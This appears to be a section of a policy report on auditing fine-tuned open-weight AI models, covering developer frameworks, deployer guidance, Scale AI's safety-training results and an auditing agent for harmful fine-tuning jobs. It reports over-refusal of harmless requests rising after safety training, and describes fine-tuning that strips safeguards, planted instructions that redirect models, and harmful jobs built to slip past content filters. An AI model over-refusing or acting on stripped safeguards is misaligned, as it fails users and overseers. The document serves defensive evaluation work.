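In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the model developer Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers only open-weight models at or near the frontier. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to consider the whole range of versions that other people could make from the weights, and they sort those people into four tiers:

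- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks for getting around refusals.
- **Skilled developers** fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public tools.
- **Professional teams** can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, money and computing comparable to a developer's, and they also hold proprietary data.

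Under the framework, developers judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through fine-tuning. This standard is more demanding than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, which assumed an attacker who had a large computing budget but had to gather the data. Concordia AI and Z.ai also point out that the tiers interact, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A skill learned from private records, as in METR's example of the biology start-up, could spread the same way.

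The standard implies a margin below the danger threshold to allow for what a well-resourced actor could add. Concordia AI and Z.ai agree that the bar should be lower for open weights, but they leave the size of the margin to the developer's overall judgement.

Estimating that allowance is the hard part, because the developer doesn't have the top tier's data. The framework recommends simulating the attack and cites OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as an example. But a developer who repeated this exercise still wouldn't know what a working laboratory's archive could add.

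Staged release might help. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights. During such a period, a developer could have a few partners fine-tune the model on their own records and report only its scores before and after. These partners couldn't represent every future deployer, but their results would give the developer some data for setting its allowance for the effects of fine-tuning.

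The framework also scales scrutiny to the model's capability. Releases that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while those well below the frontier get a simplified evaluation. This saves money, but it ranks models by ability before customisation. A middling model could become unusually capable in one field after training on records that nobody else has, and a simplified evaluation is unlikely to reveal that.

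The re-testing rule may be the most useful part for private data. Under it, developers should re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Concordia AI and Z.ai address the rule to developers. If it also applied to deployers, a laboratory that fine-tuned a model on a small virology archive would have to re-test the model. The EU's one-third rule would not cover the same run. The re-testing rule would need to define "material", because a cautious company might otherwise re-test after every minor update and a careless one might never do so.

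### The deployer tests its own version

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced it on Microsoft's behalf. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias). It starts from the premise that a company running its own copy may have to supply the filters and monitoring that a closed model's provider would normally handle.

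Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the downloaded file matches the one the developer published. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature cannot verify the customised model. The deployer would have to sign that version itself and record which data it was fine-tuned on.

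The guidance treats fine-tuning mainly as a threat to safeguards. According to Markovic, it warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks, so a company that checks only the quality of the model's work wouldn't notice. This is a good reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, but Markovic mentions no test for dangerous skills that the company's own data might have added.

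The accompanying test suite, Model Risk Bench, follows a similar pattern. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), NVIDIA presented it on December 1 as a way to assess a model's capabilities and risks, train it to behave more safely, and then evaluate its behaviour again. The second evaluation checks whether the safety training worked. An audit of private fine-tuning would need the same comparison before and after the deployer's own specialist training, and would have to look for new abilities as well as lost safeguards.

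Scale AI, which sells training data and model customisation, published a worked example on the same day. It trained two of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to reduce risks covered by the guidance. The table gives results from Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| What Scale measured | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
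| Risk score on dangerous requests, thinking on | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score on dangerous requests, thinking off | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal of harmless requests, thinking on | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests for improper profiling declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Planted instructions to waste computing ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% |

The first three rows come from FORTRESS, a Scale benchmark with 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Including the harmless prompts is good practice, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The first stage of training cut Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals, but the later stages made the model refuse more harmless requests.

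All of these tests measure how the models behave. Scale also checked capability, but only to make sure that the training hadn't damaged it. Lightning's accuracy on a graduate-level science test didn't fall, and Bolt followed instructions about as well as before. A higher score would reassure a company checking for damage, but an auditor looking for new dangers would want to know why it had risen, especially in biology or hacking.

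Even after the safety training, Lightning had a higher risk score with thinking off (38.1) than the original model had with thinking on (25.8). A deployer that turned thinking off to save money could therefore lose more safety than the training had added. An audit has to test the settings the deployer will use, as well as those under which the model performs best.

In a second announcement, *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), Scale AI also reports adding capability through further training. The company trained Lightning to search the web and combine evidence from many sources. The resulting agent scored 7 to 11 points above the released model on each of four research benchmarks, and the gains held after Scale blocked web pages that copied the answers. Scale also fine-tuned a small open model to write intelligence reports for a customer in the US Department of War. Scale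 says this model outperforms systems built on frontier models at less than 1% of the cost and can run offline on portable devices.

The announcement reports no FORTRESS score or test of dangerous capabilities for either specialist model. Neither model is necessarily dangerous, but training gpt-oss to browse the web had raised its score on hands-on laboratory knowledge by about eight points. A better research agent might therefore also be better at gathering scattered information about weapons. Running the same biology tests on Lightning before and after the research training would be a simple way to check this.

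Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the training that produced the improvements. It also wrote FORTRESS, the profiling test, and the safety data used to train Lightning. As with Thomson Reuters' internal tests, this could make the gains look larger than they are. Bolt also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas missing from its training data, which is some evidence against this, though those requests came from Scale's test too. An independent evaluation with new questions would provide stronger evidence.

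Scale reports that the profiling training took 27 chip-hours and cost about $186. At that price, a deployer could probably afford several runs, which would help to separate a real change from chance. Designing a good test of dangerous capabilities is likely to cost far more than running one.

### The host inspects each job

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has the customer's data, the original model and the finished model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could use all three to recognise harmful fine-tuning jobs. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read and summarise the training data, question both models and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and a score at or above a chosen cutoff counted as an alarm.

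The researchers tested the agent on eight models they had deliberately made harmful, using methods that ordinary content filters on the training data miss, and on five harmless models. They ran 20 audits of each model with each combination of tools, for a total of more than 1,400. With every tool available, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it raised an alarm in 1% of its audits of harmless models. When it could only question the models, it detected 1.4%. Access to the customer's data therefore matters a great deal for this kind of audit.

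These rates look different once harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs, of which ten are harmful. The expected results are:

| | Harmful jobs | Harmless jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| No alarm | 4 | 9,890 | 9,894 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 95% of the alarms would be false, so the host couldn't fairly ban every customer the agent flagged. It could still use the agent to choose jobs for closer review. People would examine 106 jobs instead of 10,000 and would see about six of the ten harmful ones.

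The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits of just five harmless models. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which would mean about 500 false alarms in the example. Repeated audits of the same five models are also less informative than audits of 100 different ones. At a cutoff high enough to avoid that one false alarm, the same version of the agent detected only 6.2% of the harmful jobs.

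Egler and colleagues got better results by giving the findings of ten audits to another agent, which could investigate further before deciding whether a job was harmful. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the models, this method detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single basic audit costs about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the experiment cost $120. If ten audits cost ten times as much, the combined method would add roughly 8% to the price of a job. A host can't expect the 56.2% detection rate for $1, because that result came from a more expensive version of the single agent.

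The agent also tests for harmful behaviour, not for the capabilities that private data can add. Its instructions are to check whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether any harmful replies are specific enough to use, and whether the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. The researchers assume that the original model is harmless and look for bad behaviour introduced by fine-tuning. A vaccine company's fine-tuning job could therefore get a low score even if the company's records had made the model much better at dangerous biology, as long as the model still refused harmful requests.

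One harmless biology job in the experiment trained a model on information about proteins involved in disease. The agent gave the job high risk scores because it flagged the data as containing false medical information. Such an alarm might bring a biology job to a reviewer's attention, but for a reason unrelated to what the model has learned.

To detect a new skill, the host would have to run fairly large capability tests on both models with refusals removed. If both models answer about half of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is about seven points when the results are treated as independent, so a five-point gain could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Even then, a host that flagged every gain of more than two standard errors would stop about 230 of every 10,000 jobs that had added no skill, so it would need to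 retest the flagged models with fresh questions before drawing conclusions.

If hosted audits became intrusive or slow, some customers would move to open-weight models on their own hardware, where nobody would inspect the job. Hosts therefore have a reason to keep the first check quick.

### Confidential records

Many companies run open-weight models because they don't want outsiders to see their data. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes this privacy as a main advantage for organisations that handle trade secrets or regulated information. An audit that required a hospital to send its records to an outside company would remove that advantage. Sending only the fine-tuned model might also expose the records, because a fine-tuned model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data.

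An audit on the deployer's own premises would reduce the risk of exposing the customised model. The auditor could bring the questions and grading software on a computer with no network connection, and the deployer could load the original and customised models onto it. The computer would grade the answers, and only the scores would leave the building. Both sides would then delete their material. This would also protect the auditor's questions, since a good set of questions about biological weapons is sensitive and loses its value if companies can train on it.

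The auditor would need to confirm that it had tested the model the company uses. It could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would change if the deployer later substituted another version. A dishonest company could still present a weak model at the audit, but an inspector could detect this by comparing the fingerprint with that of the model in daily use.

Withholding the records would weaken a search for deliberate sabotage more than a measurement of new abilities. Egler and colleagues' agent was nearly useless at finding sabotage when it could only question the models. Measuring a new ability mainly requires the model and good questions. The format of the training data can affect the results, as it did in the chess experiment, but the deployer's staff could supply suitable prompts without revealing client files. An on-site audit could be more realistic than an outside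 test because it could include the deployer's document store and software.

### Thousands of variants and repeated tests

People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and there are far more ordinary customised models. Nobody could test each one the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Even at $450,000 each, the amount Thomson Reuters spent on its final training run, 10,000 such tests would cost $4.5 billion.

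Auditing a finished model is much cheaper because the deployer has already trained it. Limiting the duty to high-risk fields also makes sense. If 200 of 10,000 customised models used records from virology, chemistry or computer security, and each audit cost $5,000, auditing those 200 would cost $1 million, compared with $50 million for all 10,000. Most of the extra money would go on testing models trained on loan files, contracts and customer complaints.

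A rule based on the data's field would need exceptions. Circuit-broken models recovered their suppressed biology knowledge after training on unrelated text, so a deployer that starts from such a model should repeat the biology tests whatever data it uses. Field boundaries can also be unclear. A company that trains an agent to maintain its computer network may improve the same skills that an attacker needs, even if it would never call its data security records. The rule would have to cover what the model learns to do as well as the subject of the documents.

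Duplication is a fair complaint too. If 100 hospitals fine-tune the same model on similar records, they shouldn't all have to repeat the developer's evaluation. The developer could publish scores for the original model and for a version without refusals. Each hospital could then test only the abilities that its training might have changed, which fits Concordia AI and Z.ai's advice to re-test the affected components. The hospitals could also share the cost of a detailed audit of a few representative models.

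Some repetition is still worthwhile, because fine-tuning results vary between runs and two hospitals with similar records may use different methods. If the first five models show no gain in dangerous skills, a short check may be enough for the rest, but if any of the five shows a large gain, the others need a closer look.

### Small companies

A fixed testing cost falls hardest on small companies. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens costs a few hundred dollars in computing, so a $5,000 audit would cost more than ten times as much as the training. Computing is usually a small part of such a project's cost, but the audit would still be a noticeable expense for a start-up. Few small companies also have staff who can write a serious biology or hacking test. If only large companies could afford to comply, audits would undermine one of the main benefits of open weights,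 that they let smaller organisations compete.

Exempting small companies would be the simplest remedy, but it would exempt METR's start-up. A laboratory with ten employees and an unusual archive could build a more dangerous model than a bank with 100,000 employees. A better remedy would keep the duty for high-risk fields and reduce its cost. A government institute could write the tests, keep the questions secret and send trained staff to run them, charging small companies lower fees. The bank would need only ordinary safety checks unless it trained a model in one of those fields.

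Malicious companies won't volunteer for an audit, which limits what audits can achieve. An audit could still warn a well-meaning company, such as METR's start-up, before it accidentally published a dangerous model. Websites that host open-weight models could help by asking for test results before they publish a customised model in a high-risk field. Concordia AI and Z.ai regard these platforms as one of the main remaining points of control after release, though they note that restrictions on an original model often don't carry over to modified copies. A determined attacker could publish elsewhere, so the check would mainly catch careless releases.

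### Who is liable

Casper and colleagues point out that when several companies, often in different countries, have modified a model in turn, it is hard to decide who is responsible for the harm it causes. Concordia AI and Z.ai treat the question as unsettled. A developer can argue that it never saw the data that made the model dangerous, and the deployer can argue that it bought or downloaded a general-purpose model and had no reason to expect the result.

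Making the original developer responsible for most derivatives, as SB 1047 would have done, would encourage it to test thoroughly before release but might also discourage it from publishing weights. Making only the deployer liable would put responsibility on the company that chose the fine-tuning data. But a small start-up couldn't compensate the victims of a large attack, so the threat of liability might affect it very little.

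Responsibility could instead depend on what each company was able to check. The developer would be responsible for dangers that reasonable worst-case fine-tuning should have revealed, the deployer for any new skill that its own data added, and the host for any inspection it had promised to carry out. Audit records would make this division workable because a court could compare the scores of the original and customised models to see roughly when the dangerous ability appeared.

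Such records could also discourage testing. A company that discovers a danger and releases the model anyway is in a worse legal position than one that never tested, so lawyers may advise companies not to test. A legal duty to test in high-risk fields would remove that incentive, since failing to test would itself be a breach. Lawmakers could add some protection for companies that promptly report a dangerous result and withhold the model.
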